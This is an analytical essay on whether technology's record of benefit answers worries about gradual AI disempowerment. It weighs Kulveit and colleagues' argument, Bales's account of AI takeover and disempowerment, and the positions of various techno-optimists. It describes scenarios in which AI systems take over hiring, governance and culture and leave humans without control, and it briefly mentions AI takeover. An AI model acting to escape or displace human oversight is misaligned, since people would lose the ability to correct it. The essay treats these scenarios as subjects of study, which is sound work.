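# Is technological progress beneficial by default, and does that answer worries about AI disempowerment?

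## The worry about lost human influence and the reply from progress

Over the past two centuries, as technology has advanced, people in most of the world have come to live longer and earn more. Many people conclude from this that technology is beneficial by default, meaning that we should expect a new technology to do more good than harm unless there is specific evidence against it. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), this presumption becomes an argument from past progress: earlier inventions benefited people, so AI probably will too, and worries about people losing influence over their economies, governments and culture carry little weight.

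The worry is disempowerment, a lasting loss of people's ability to command resources or affect collective outcomes. Writers on AI risk have mostly pictured it as a sudden event in which machines or their owners seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) describes a slower route that requires no seizure of power. Firms, governments and audiences replace human work and judgement with AI one step at a time, because the AI is cheaper or better.

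Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the reply from progress. In their summary, they ask whether technological disruption has not usually improved human welfare, and they answer that economies, states and cultures have steadily served human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". A later version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, repeats the exchange almost word for word. They accept the good record but deny that it carries over to AI, because they think it depended on the need for human participation, which AI may remove.

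The historical record is evidence of how likely a new technology is to benefit people while employers, rulers and audiences depend on them. The question about AI is how likely it is to benefit people once that dependence has ended. On this view, the record contains almost no cases where it has ended, however long the record is.

### How much AI does on its own in late 2026

The dependence plainly remains, but it is weakening fast in AI development, where companies now use their models to build the next ones. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, claimed that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Both the figure and the definition of "leads" are Anthropic's own.

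On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provided outside evidence after spending eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives these as the central figures, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the acceleration. Outsiders cannot properly check the estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

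AI can also speed up work without replacing the people who do it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that researchers still control the process and use the models mainly as assistants, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who took METR to conclude that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

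The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that, by June, Claude was producing code faster than Anthropic's staff could review it. A company in a race has an obvious reason to reduce that review. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of publicly available models are becoming harder to measure as they grow. Software research suits AI unusually well because computers can check much of the output, so none of these figures applies directly to nursing, policing or government.

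### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims. They call a societal system "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what people want, individually or together. The same word in the phrase "aligned AI" means AI that reliably does what the people it serves want, and much of the argument turns on the gap between the two, since a whole economy might drift away from human wishes while every AI system in it does its assigned job. In order, and in paraphrase, the claims are these:

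1. People take part in large systems, such as economies and governments, whose outcomes broadly match what people want. Nothing makes that match automatic.
2. Two things maintain it: deliberate acts such as voting and consumer choice, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the reliance shrinks, people lose some of both kinds of control, and outcomes may drift away from what they want.
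4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can worsen the failures in others.
6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people will probably end up disempowered, and in the extreme unable even to feed and protect themselves. The authors count that as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

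The first claim is more modest than it may look. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have confiscated property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They argue that these regimes still needed people to function, which left people some influence and meant that a system that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed.

The argument depends mostly on implicit control. Explicit control is what people do on purpose to steer a system, such as voting, striking, boycotting, or buying from a firm because they approve of it. Implicit control requires no such intention. An employer who cannot run the plant without workers has a reason to care whether they are healthy and trained, and a finance minister who relies on income tax has a reason to want high incomes, whatever either of them feels about the public. The paper blurs the boundary slightly, since the summary lists consumer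 choice as explicit control while the chapter on the economy counts ordinary shopping as implicit.

That blur matters little because the two kinds of control are connected, and this connection makes the third claim plausible. A strike works only if the employer cannot replace the strikers. The loser of an election has more reason to accept the result if they still need the voters to pay taxes and staff the ministries. If employers and governments no longer relied on people, explicit instruments such as strikes and elections would remain legal but have less force.

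It is unclear how much of technology's good record is explained by society's reliance on people. Kulveit and colleagues write "only because" in their summary, but their chapter on states makes the much weaker claim that the implicit pressures from this reliance may matter even more than elections do. If the need for people explains nearly all past welfare gains, those gains tell us little about a world that no longer needs them, but if law, habit, sympathy and democratic institutions explain a good share, some of what made earlier technology beneficial would survive automation. They say that implicit control is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen it absent. That is a fair warning, but it also means that nobody has been able to test their explanation against its rivals in a world that doesn't need people.

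The later claims are even more tentative. Systems "might" drift, AI "may" follow bad incentives more effectively, and disempowerment is the "likely" result if the drift goes far. A critic of the disempowerment arguments can accept that people lose some influence when they lose economic usefulness and still deny that this loss leads to catastrophe.

### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee as their example. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas help produce it mostly for money. The customer can pay them because he or she also does work that somebody values. People are thus both the main buyers and the main suppliers in the economy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product, and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, has stayed near 60% for over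 a century.

Earlier machines left the loop intact because they either made workers more productive or took over a narrow task, such as weaving, washing clothes or arithmetic, and the workers moved on to whatever the machines could not do. A calculator does the sum, but somebody has to know which sum to do and why. AI may do both, which would leave displaced workers with no higher-level work to move into.

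The paper includes a simplified model of this, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh. In the model, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before the economy reaches full automation, when machines can do virtually all work more cheaply than people. The collapse depends on the share of tasks left to people falling to zero within a fixed time, which the model assumes and so cannot show will happen. But the model does show that people would also see a long run of rising wages early in such a process, which is a problem for the argument from past progress.

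Firms can shift work and decisions from people to AI without anyone having bad intentions. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to one that does not. Training a person takes years, while copying a trained model takes only computing power. Employers owe their staff minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, but have almost no comparable obligations when they use AI. Students and companies that expect a field to be automated also invest less in human skill there, and the resulting shortage makes AI more necessary.

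This argument is weakest on ownership. Around 40% of income already goes to the human owners of capital, who would still collect the proceeds if machines did all the work. A labour share of zero would then amount to power concentration, in which a few people gain control while most lose it, though humanity as a whole might be richer. Kulveit and colleagues grant that people could live well on capital income, government transfers or a basic income. They reply that owners may lose control of what they own once AI systems handle hiring, investment and purchasing too fast and on too large a scale for any person to follow. That is a prediction about how well people can supervise machines, and data on the labour share cannot settle it.

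### The state

Governments need taxpayers, clerks, soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, attribute much of modern political inclusion to that need, because a government that wants a skilled workforce and a willing army has a reason to pay for schools and extend rights. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse an order, and has to consider that the public may revolt.

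AI weakens each of these ties separately. Taxes on the profits of AI companies can replace taxes on wages. Surveillance software can identify a protest's organisers before it starts, and autonomous weapons fire without the hesitation a conscript might feel. Software can also draft and interpret so many laws that citizens need their own software to read them. Elections could continue throughout, while politicians rely on AI systems for advice, draft bills and explanations of existing law. Competition between countries encourages these changes, because a government that keeps people in these roles on principle may fall behind one that does not.

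The evidence comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income, such as oil revenue, that does not depend on taxing their citizens' work. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the elites and the army and have less need to listen to anyone else. They are the closest existing case to a state that can do without its people, but only a partial one, because an oil-rich government still hires human soldiers, police and officials. It is reasonable to infer from this what would happen if a government did not depend on its people at all, but the inference goes well beyond anything anyone has observed. These governments' remaining dependence on people might be what restrains them now, or it might matter little.

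### Culture

Songs, recipes and creeds have so far survived only where people passed them on. Kulveit and colleagues treat such things as variants that compete to spread, roughly as genes do. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, and others because they exploit those people's weaknesses. But a creed that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with their community, which has set a rough limit on the damage. If AI systems come to write, select, transmit and consume most cultural material, that limit disappears, because an idea could then spread among AI systems even if it only harmed people.

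Their example, in which they say the actual harm was small, is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users published their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then adopt a similar persona after a few lines of prompting.

This is the most speculative part of the argument. It is also hard to assess, as its proponents acknowledge, because culture shapes what people want. If a future population is content with machine-made stories and machine companions, an observer cannot easily tell whether the culture has satisfied people's wishes or changed them. "Satisfying what people want" is therefore a much worse measure for culture than for a product like coffee.

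### How the losses feed one another

One objection is that the systems check each other. Voters can tax the AI companies, governments can regulate what machines publish, and the public can shame both companies and governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the systems can influence each other for good or bad. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their economic power to win favorable policies and public attitudes, through the same channels that reformers later used against them.

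They also argue that using one system to rescue another can move the problem without solving it. Their best example is redistribution. If automation cuts wages, the government could tax the AI companies and pay citizens an income. Citizens could then afford to eat, but they would depend for income on a government that their taxes used to fund. The government would gain economic leverage over them as they lost theirs over it. Their welfare would then depend on its continued goodwill when, by the argument about states above, its reasons for goodwill would be weakening.

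This point is stronger than the general one about channels. The most common remedy for lost wages is to tax and transfer, and the argument identifies a drawback that a larger transfer would not remove. It doesn't show that the remedy fails. Pensioners also depend on governments and are not politically helpless, although they live among working taxpayers who expect to become pensioners themselves. And if the channels are neutral, a well-run state can repair a failing economy as well as be corrupted by it. The case for expecting decline is that companies, governments and individuals all have the same incentive to hand more over to AI, so no system is free of the pressure. The feedback argument makes it harder to say whether people would notice and resist in time.

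### What counts as disempowerment

The word "disempowerment" covers very different outcomes, and one reader may picture starvation while another pictures a comfortable retirement. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes two senses of the power that could be lost. Power-to is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, and power-over is the ability to get other people to do what they would not otherwise have done.

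Bales then distinguishes different forms of disempowerment. Domination is being subject to another's illegitimate power. The power has to be illegitimate because a basketball coach who drills a willing team has power over the players but does not disempower them. Incapacitation is losing the power to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales defines disenfranchisement for the species as a whole, so, oddly, a world under a single human dictator would not count, since a human still decides.

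These distinctions reveal a gap in the quickest argument for the worry, which infers "people will lose power" from "AI systems will become powerful". The inference holds for power-over, since nobody can dominate without someone else being dominated, but it fails for power-to. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gains wealth and also gives millions of others more years in which to do things. Getting from capable AI to disempowered people therefore requires a further premise, such as that the AI takes resources people need or that someone uses it to rule them. Bales examines takeovers by AI systems with goals of their own and sets aside the case Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which many modest systems together cause a loss of control that none of them aims at. His vocabulary fits that case well enough, but his doubts about how likely a takeover is do not bear on it directly.

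Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence falls, though they may stay rich. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways livelier than ever and can reach wider audiences, but are marginal within the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs. Either kind can also vary in whether all humans lose influence or most lose it to a few, and in whether the loss comes by force or peacefully. A coup with an army of obedient robots is violent and leaves a handful of humans in charge, while gradual disempowerment, as the paper describes it, is peaceful and may eventually leave nobody in charge.

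In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Leong (2024) shared a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung on the Effective Altruism Forum. Matthew Barnett objected in the comments that Dung's notion of disempowerment was too vague because it did not distinguish a world of permanent poverty and oppression from one where humans receive less than 1% of world income but live very well. Barnett regards the second world as acceptable and more or less the default. Dung conceded that he could have defined the term more clearly and said he had mainly meant oppression or extinction.

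The second world is at least arithmetically possible. If $Y$ is world income and $s$ is the human share, people receive $sY$. Suppose $s$ falls from 1 to 0.01 while the population stays constant. People are better off on average once the economy has grown more than a hundredfold, which takes about 156 years at 3% a year and under 18 years at 30%. Living standards can therefore rise even as the human share collapses. People in that world would suffer relative but not absolute disempowerment, and in Bales's terms they would not be incapacitated.

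Land and other things in fixed supply behave differently. If humans and machines spend the same fraction of their income on land, then whoever has 1% of the income can afford 1% of the land, however large $Y$ becomes. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could outbid people in this way for land, energy and raw materials in a booming economy. People could avoid this if they already owned the land and kept it, or if machines had little use for land. But keeping it depends on property law, and it is not clear who makes the law in the world Barnett describes.

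His description gives the income and the standard of living, and adds that people are "generally treated well", but it doesn't say who treats them well or what would happen if they stopped. If the AI systems, or their few owners, could withdraw the good treatment at will, then on one influential view of domination people are already dominated, even if nobody ever withdraws it. If some humans still direct the machines, most people have lost their say, but humanity as a whole has not. If no humans do, humanity as a whole has lost its say, though people live comfortably. Bales considers a larger-scale version, in which people keep a flourishing Earth while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. He leaves it somewhat open whether "disempowerment" is the right word for this, because the answer depends partly on whether one thinks the arrangement is bad.

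The argument from past progress applies differently to each of these losses. Longer lives and higher incomes are evidence about power-to, so they count fairly directly against incapacitation, provided that whatever caused them persists. They are not direct evidence about who would make the decisions in Barnett's world, because people can grow richer under rulers they cannot remove.

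## What "beneficial by default" means and how it enters the argument

People who call technology beneficial by default can mean any of four things. Some mean that technology has done more good than harm so far (the record), or that a new technology will do more good than harm on average (the forecast). Others mean that societies tend to fix whatever harm a technology causes (the correction claim). Others are proposing a rule that anyone who wants to restrict a new technology must first show that it is dangerous (the burden rule).

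Someone can accept any one of these and reject the rest. The record of past technologies could be excellent and the forecast for the next one poor, if it lacks what made the earlier ones good. The forecast could be good even if societies never fixed anything, as long as the harms stayed small. The burden rule is a policy, so it can be wise or unwise but not true or false. A pessimist about technology might favour the rule because they think officials are bad at identifying dangerous inventions, and an optimist might oppose it because they think the rare failures are permanent.

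Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, made the correction claim in September 2019, when a journalist asked him what anyone could do about climate change. With enough ingenuity and determination, he replied, "you can invent your way out of any box". In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher treats this as a classic example of techno-optimism, the view that technology combined with human effort is the key to a better world. But Bezos said that inventing a way out requires people to set themselves strong goals and work at them.

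Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* proposes a mechanism that would make correction more or less automatic. Developers make technology safe as they build it, because otherwise nobody would use it. Nobody would drive a car that blew up every so often, or turned right when the driver wanted to go left. This works when the customer suffers the harm, but much less well for harms like exhaust fumes, which mostly affect other people. When a firm replaces its clerks with AI, the firm is the customer and may be satisfied with the product. The clerks bear the loss, but they can't prevent it by refusing to buy the product because they aren't the ones buying it.

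### Averages and shares

Each of the four readings can hold for technology as a whole and fail for a particular technology. If a society adopts a hundred technologies, of which ninety-nine bring a benefit of 10 each and one does 500 worth of damage, the net benefit is 490. Someone who knew only that the next technology came from the same source would reasonably expect it to be worth 4.9. But anyone who could have recognised the harmful one in advance should have rejected it, despite the positive average.

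Leaded petrol made engines run better, but it also poisoned the air for decades before governments banned it. A person can know this and still hold that technology has done good overall. The burden rule has exceptions too. In most countries a company can simply sell a new kitchen gadget, but it must show that a new drug is safe and works before selling it. Few people think that supporting drug licensing commits them to pessimism about technology.

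The readings can also hold for totals without holding for shares. Suppose a machine triples a country's output from 100 to 300, while the labour share falls from 60% to 25%. Workers' income rises from 60 to 75 and owners' income rises from 40 to 225, so both groups are richer. But the owners' income has gone from two-thirds of the workers' income to three times as much. To the extent that money buys influence over the law, the workers have lost influence despite being richer.

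So a forecast of higher average income doesn't settle who will make the decisions, and neither does the correction claim if the correction is only a payment for lost wages. The burden rule may have this problem most severely, because if objectors must prove that a technology does more harm than good overall, a technology that makes everyone richer and a few people dominant will pass without anyone examining the dominance.

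In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, while the other 98% goes to the rest of society. This is relevant evidence about who gains as a consumer, and it answers the crude complaint that inventors keep everything, but it doesn't show who makes the decisions. It also describes people who had incomes to spend on the new products, and people worried about full automation think that may change.

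### Danaher and Königs on what optimism requires

The forecast needs a standard for how good the expected future must be before someone counts as an optimist about technology, and Danaher sets a high one. He defines optimism as a commitment to the view that good prevails over bad, and techno-optimism as the version in which technology plays a key part in making that happen. He reaches this definition by reversing the philosopher Paul Prescott's definition of pessimism as the view that bad prevails over good.

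Danaher rejects a lower bar, on which an optimist need only think that things are getting better. Suppose that life is bad on balance, and that the future will be the same except that each of us gets an extra ice cream every week. This is an improvement, but hardly grounds for optimism. One could require a substantial improvement instead, but would then have to specify how large, whether ten times better or a hundred. Danaher thinks every answer is arbitrary except the point at which good begins to outweigh bad, which is the bar he already proposes. He also objects that "better" needs something to compare with. The world might have been many different ways, so people could make themselves optimists or pessimists by choosing a convenient comparison.

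The philosopher Peter Königs disagrees. He thinks that someone who firmly believes technology will make the world a much better place is plainly a techno-optimist, whatever she thinks about the balance of good and bad in the universe. The high bar seems even odder for single technologies, since a person can be optimistic about gene editing without expecting it to tip that balance. Danaher could answer, as Königs acknowledges, that he was proposing a more useful concept rather than trying to capture ordinary usage. So Königs also argues from what people need the concept for. They ask whether optimism is justified because they want to know whether to promote, regulate or stop technology, and for that they need to know whether it will make things better or worse.

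For decisions about AI, Königs has the stronger argument. A vaccine can improve a world that remains bad on balance, and it would be absurd to refuse it because the world would still be bad. Danaher's complaint about convenient comparisons is also much weaker here, because someone who has to choose compares the options open to them, which leaves far less room to pick a flattering comparison.

Königs defines optimism in a way that accounts for risk, which the formula "technology makes things better" ignores. On his account, an optimist believes that a technology has a favourable distribution of impacts and probabilities. This means that, given how good and how likely each possible outcome is, we should prefer having the technology to the status quo. He tests the definition on three examples. The first technology is certain to do good, and the second is very likely to do a lot of good, with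 a small chance of slight harm. Both distributions are favourable. The third technology has roughly an 80% chance of a net benefit and a 20% chance of causing human extinction. Königs calls a person who believes this a pessimist, even though she thinks the technology will probably do good.

He attaches no values to the outcomes, but illustrative ones show why he is right. Let the benefit be worth +10 and extinction −1,000. The expected value is

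$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-1000) = 8 - 200 = -192.$$

The result does not depend on an especially pessimistic figure for the loss from extinction. At a 20% risk, any loss more than four times the benefit makes the expected value negative. If the benefit is $B$ and the loss is $L$, the expected value is positive only when the probability of the loss is below $B/(B+L)$. With the figures above, that limit is 10/1,010, or just under 1%, so even a technology with a 99% chance of doing good would have a slightly negative expected value.

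Optimists can use the formula too. If the benefit is worth 5,000 instead of 10, the same 80% and 20% give an expected value of +3,800. People who expect AI to cure most diseases could accept everything Königs says about the definition and still call the gamble favourable, at least if they are willing to assign extinction a fixed value and weigh it against other outcomes. Königs leaves that question open and says that many distributions are hard to judge even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. The same formula applies to disempowerment. It may be a smaller loss than extinction, but it could also be permanent, and someone might think it more likely.

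"AI will probably be beneficial" and "AI is a favourable bet" are different claims, and the argument from past progress supports the first more directly than the second. The Argument, a magazine, discusses a forecast of income per person that illustrates the difference. On one line, growth continues at about its existing trend. On another, income per person falls to zero because humans are extinct. The magazine finds the forecast almost comically unhelpful, but more honest than reasoning that starts from a liking for technology and concludes that wealth will rise smoothly. Extending the historical trend produces only the first line, without giving a probability for the others.

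Königs's comparison with the status quo also leaves out the options a government usually has besides accepting or refusing AI, such as slowing its development. Suppose that fast development brings a benefit of 10 with a 0.5% risk of losing 1,000, while slower development brings a benefit of 8, because some of the gains come late, with a 0.1% risk of the same loss. The fast path has an expected value of 4.95 and the slow one about 6.99. Both are better than having no AI, but the slow path is the better of the two. The fast path would be better if the difference in risk were small enough or if delay lost enough of the benefit. These numbers are not estimates of the real risks, but the example shows that a person can be an optimist about AI in Königs's sense and have a good reason to slow it.

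Optimists can also differ about whose good they have in mind. Danaher allows it to be the good of one person, a society, humanity or everything that exists, and he deliberately leaves room for optimists who expect our descendants to be non-human. Such an optimist might consider a world that machines run for their own benefit a success. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the future and still disagree about whether to call it progress or disempowerment.

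Danaher thinks that strong forms of techno-optimism would require knowledge nobody has, and that only a modest form, based on people's ability to make a difference, may be defensible. Königs agrees that optimism is hard to justify. Danaher's modest form is particularly awkward to use against worries about disempowerment, because it assumes that people will keep their ability to make a difference, and the worry is that they will lose it.

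### The argument in four steps

The argument from past progress rarely appears in full. Reconstructed so that each step is visible, it runs like this:

1. Technology has made people better off overall.
2. AI is technology of the same relevant kind.
3. So AI will probably make people better off.
4. If AI will probably make people better off, then lost influence is no good reason to slow or redirect it.

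Step 1 claims that technological progress has so far made people better off overall. The evidence on welfare is strong enough to make this a reasonable starting point, despite the exceptions. The claim doesn't cover influence unless "better off" includes having a say, in which case the evidence would have to cover political power as well as income and health.

Step 2 goes from technology's past record to a forecast about AI, and it depends on the word "relevant". AI is a technology, but the forecast holds only if AI shares the features that made earlier technology good for people. If those features were low prices and useful products, AI may well share them. Kulveit and colleagues believe, however, that employers and rulers treated people well largely because they needed them. If they are right, an AI that removes that need differs from earlier technology in the relevant way, even if it is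 similar in other ways.

Andreessen (2023) asserted step 2 in *Why AI will save the world*, an essay that his investment firm, a16z, published that June. He called AI quite possibly the best thing our civilization has ever created, at least on a par with electricity and microchips. He wrote that people own and control AI "like any other technology", and contrasted this with the killer robots of the movies. But "people" may mean people in general or just some people, so his claim would still hold if three companies owned all the AI in the world. The claim rules out a machine uprising but not power concentration. It also describes present ownership, which Kulveit and colleagues fear will become nominal.

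Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) reproduces a passage in which Andreessen lists five risks of AI. He says four are not real: AI will not kill us, ruin society, cause mass unemployment or produce ruinous inequality. He accepts the fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and remarks that this is true of any tool, starting with fire and rocks. Gradual disempowerment fits awkwardly into this list, since it requires neither bad people nor a machine that comes to life. His denials of mass unemployment and ruinous inequality come closest to answering it, so a reply based on this passage has to rely on them rather than on the comparison with fire.

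In the same essay, Andreessen observes that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each set off a moral panic. A run of false alarms is some evidence that the next alarm is false, but it is weaker evidence when the new alarm concerns something different. People who feared the radio did not fear that it would do their jobs and advise their governments, as some now fear AI will. He also grants that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, often the same technologies that brought enormous benefits, and that a moral panic alone does not show there is nothing to worry about.

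Step 3 is the forecast. Writers often move to it directly from the record, without stating step 2. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, does this with the headline claim that history "reminds us that tech makes lives better, not worse". History can remind us only that technology *made* lives better. The present tense covers both past and future, so the reader moves from the record to the forecast without noticing.

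Adam Thierer, author of *Permissionless Innovation*, openly argues from technology's past benefits to AI's future ones. In a John Stossel column that PJ Media carried in September 2026, he says history shows that technology has been "a friend of humanity", and adds: "That will include AI ... if we allow it." His forecast comes with a condition about policy, which is hard to derive from the historical record because technology benefited people in countries that also tested drugs, inspected boilers and licensed pilots. Their experience may be evidence that technology does well under moderate regulation, or that it would have done even better with less, but it doesn't show how technology does when governments stand aside.

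Thierer also warns in the column that if Americans get this wrong, China will lead, and its AI will come with censorship, surveillance and control built in. He may be right, and this is a serious argument against slowing down unilaterally. But it implies that the effects of AI depend heavily on who builds it and for what purpose, as people who worry about power concentration also say. Stossel spends much of the column on other complaints, such as data centres' use of water, which he puts at 0.04% of the American total in 2024, but answering those doesn't address whether people will lose influence to AI.

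Some of the recent case for optimism is criticism of pessimists. In December 2026, RealClearPolitics listed an essay by Eric Levitz of Vox under the title *The Case for Optimism and the Trouble With AI Doomers* (2026). The title joins two subjects that need separate arguments, since how well doomers reason about a technology doesn't determine whether it turns out to be dangerous.

A good record should make people harder to persuade that the next technology is harmful. Suppose the record makes someone 95% confident that a new technology will be beneficial, which is odds of 19 to 1. She then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the technology is harmful as if it is beneficial. Her odds fall to 19 to 10, and her confidence to about 66%. If she judges the same evidence to be only twice as likely in the harmful case, her confidence falls to about 90%. Looking at the record again won't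 help her decide which factor is right. The definition of "beneficial by default" makes an exception for specific evidence, and an argument that AI will end the need for human work is at least an attempt to supply some, so repeating the default does not answer it.

Step 4 turns a forecast about welfare into policy advice. It holds only if the forecast is favourable as well as probably good, and if slower or different development would not be even better. It also assumes either that lost influence matters little compared with welfare or that societies will restore that influence later. The first assumption is about values, and a later section discusses it. The second is the correction claim. A defender who can establish none of this may fall back on the burden rule and say that the other side has not proved its case. That position is respectable, but it is a claim about who bears the burden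 of proof, and the first three steps do not support it.

The Dossier's *The Techno-Optimists Are Right* moves from step 1 to step 4 within a short definition. It defines techno-optimism first as the view that technological progress, if people let it develop freely, is a net positive force for civilization, and then as the belief that the right response to a tool like AI is to master it rather than fear it. The first claim is about outcomes and the second is about what to do, and a person might fear a technology precisely because few people will be in a position to master it. The writer, an entrepreneur, reports that research which used to take hours or days now takes minutes. He adds that AI has not replaced his judgement, and that letting it do so would be a serious mistake. His good experience is therefore with AI that leaves the human in charge, whereas the disempowerment arguments are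 about what happens after competition has made that arrangement too slow.

### What Andreessen's optimism rests on

Andreessen uses all four readings in the manifesto, sometimes within a line or two of each other. He credits technology with the rise in living standards, and he predicts that it will bring abundance for everyone. He says that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or technology created it. He also says that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, which puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to do so.

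An answer to worries about side effects would have to rest on the correction claim, and his main examples support it less than they seem to. He writes that the Green Revolution dealt with starvation, electric lighting with darkness, and vaccines with pandemics, but nearly all the problems on his list came from nature. His best example of a problem created by technology is pollution, where he notes that Americans emit less carbon per head than they did a hundred years ago. Even if he is right about all of this, he limits the claim to *material* problems. A vote that no longer matters is not a material problem, and it isn't clear what invention would solve it.

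Andreessen says little about influence. He writes that we "are, have been, and will always be the masters of technology", which combines a claim about the record so far with a forecast. He offers no mechanism there, but he does when he discusses work. He believes that technology increases the need for human labour by widening the range of things people can usefully do, and that David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Ricardo's point was that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, because his own time is better spent elsewhere.

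The guarantee covers jobs but not wages, so it is weaker than it sounds. Suppose anyone can rent a machine for $1 an hour that sews ten shirts in that time, and there are plenty of these machines. Competition then drives the price of a shirt, excluding the cloth, down to about ten cents. A person who sews one shirt an hour can still find work, but at ten cents an hour. If machines are scarce and can be put to more valuable uses than sewing, renting one costs more and the person earns more. The principle therefore protects people better when machines are scarce, but the number of machines can grow much faster than the number of people. Andreessen replies that technology raises workers' productivity and therefore their wages, and he claims 300 years of history in support. This is another appeal to the historical record, which comes from a period when machines still required people to work alongside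 them.

He also rejects the usual fallback, a universal basic income, which he writes would turn people into zoo animals for the state to farm, when they were meant to be useful, productive and proud. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he thinks it matters a great deal that people remain needed. He is concerned about the dignity of people who depend on the state for an income, while Kulveit and colleagues think such people have little influence over the state. If AI did make people unnecessary, Andreessen could not use step 4 to argue that their comfort was enough compensation, so his reply depends on the prediction that AI won't make them unnecessary.

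### Optimists who make an exception of AI

Steps 1 and 2 are separate, so a person can accept technology's good record but deny that it applies to AI. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, takes this view. Fortune (2023) described his essay "My techno-optimism" as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin opens by saying that technology is amazing and that delaying it does great harm. He then argues that AI is fundamentally different from other technology and that we should be uniquely careful with it.

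In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Buterin revisited the three attitudes from his essay: an anti-technology view, an accelerationist view and his own. He had illustrated them with versions of an internet meme in which a boy sits at a fork between a road to a bright castle and a road into darkness. The third attitude makes it harder to treat doubts about AI as doubts about technology. Buterin agrees with the accelerationists that delay is harmful in general, so by their own standards he is hardly an enemy of progress. But he does not think that maximising profit will necessarily direct effort to the right inventions, so he disagrees with Andreessen, who is confident in markets.

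Jack Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, gives a reason for the exception. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he knows AI unusually well but also has a commercial interest in people believing that it is powerful. He writes that his fear does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. Signs such as situational awareness, meaning a system's apparent grasp of its own circumstances, suggest to him that something very complex is going on inside that nobody can fully explain or predict. The builders of a loom, by contrast, could explain every part of it. If Clark is right, AI differs from most earlier machines in a way that matters for control, although people have also used medicines for centuries without knowing how they worked.

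Someone can treat AI as an exception to the claim that technological progress is beneficial by default without accepting the argument for gradual disempowerment. Clark makes the exception because AI is hard to understand, while Buterin says AI is different and then turns to the risk of human extinction. Kulveit and colleagues raise a separate worry. Even if engineers could one day explain every step an AI system takes, which would remove Clark's reason for fear, the system could still replace clerks, soldiers and taxpayers.

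## What the history of technology shows about welfare

The best evidence for the first step of the argument, that technology has made people better off, is that far more children now survive. Through most of history, about half of all children died before growing up, including in ancient Rome, imperial China and medieval England. Today about 4% do, according to Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019).

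The old figures come from skeletons and patchy records. Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson, who collected most of them, think they are more likely to be too low than too high, because infants' bones decay quickly and clerks often did not register babies who died soon after birth. Birth rates provide a separate check. If couples had raised four children each to adulthood, the population would have doubled every generation. Couples had more than four children, yet the world's population barely grew, so many of those children must have died before adulthood.

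In Sweden, which has kept good records since 1749, 40% of children died before age 15 between 1750 and 1780. Today the figure is 15% in Niger, which has the highest child mortality in the world, and about 0.3% in the safest countries.

Other measures also show improvement. The historian James Riley put global life expectancy in 1800 at about 29 years, and it is now about 73. Much of that gain comes from the same fall in child deaths, though adults live longer too. The economists François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson estimated in 2002 that 84% of people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, while the World Bank's recent estimates are around 10%. The poverty figures are less reliable than the mortality figures because they depend on estimating the value of what peasants grew, built and gathered for themselves. Critics such as the anthropologist Jason Hickel argue that the usual method undervalues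 these goods and so makes the past look poorer than it was.

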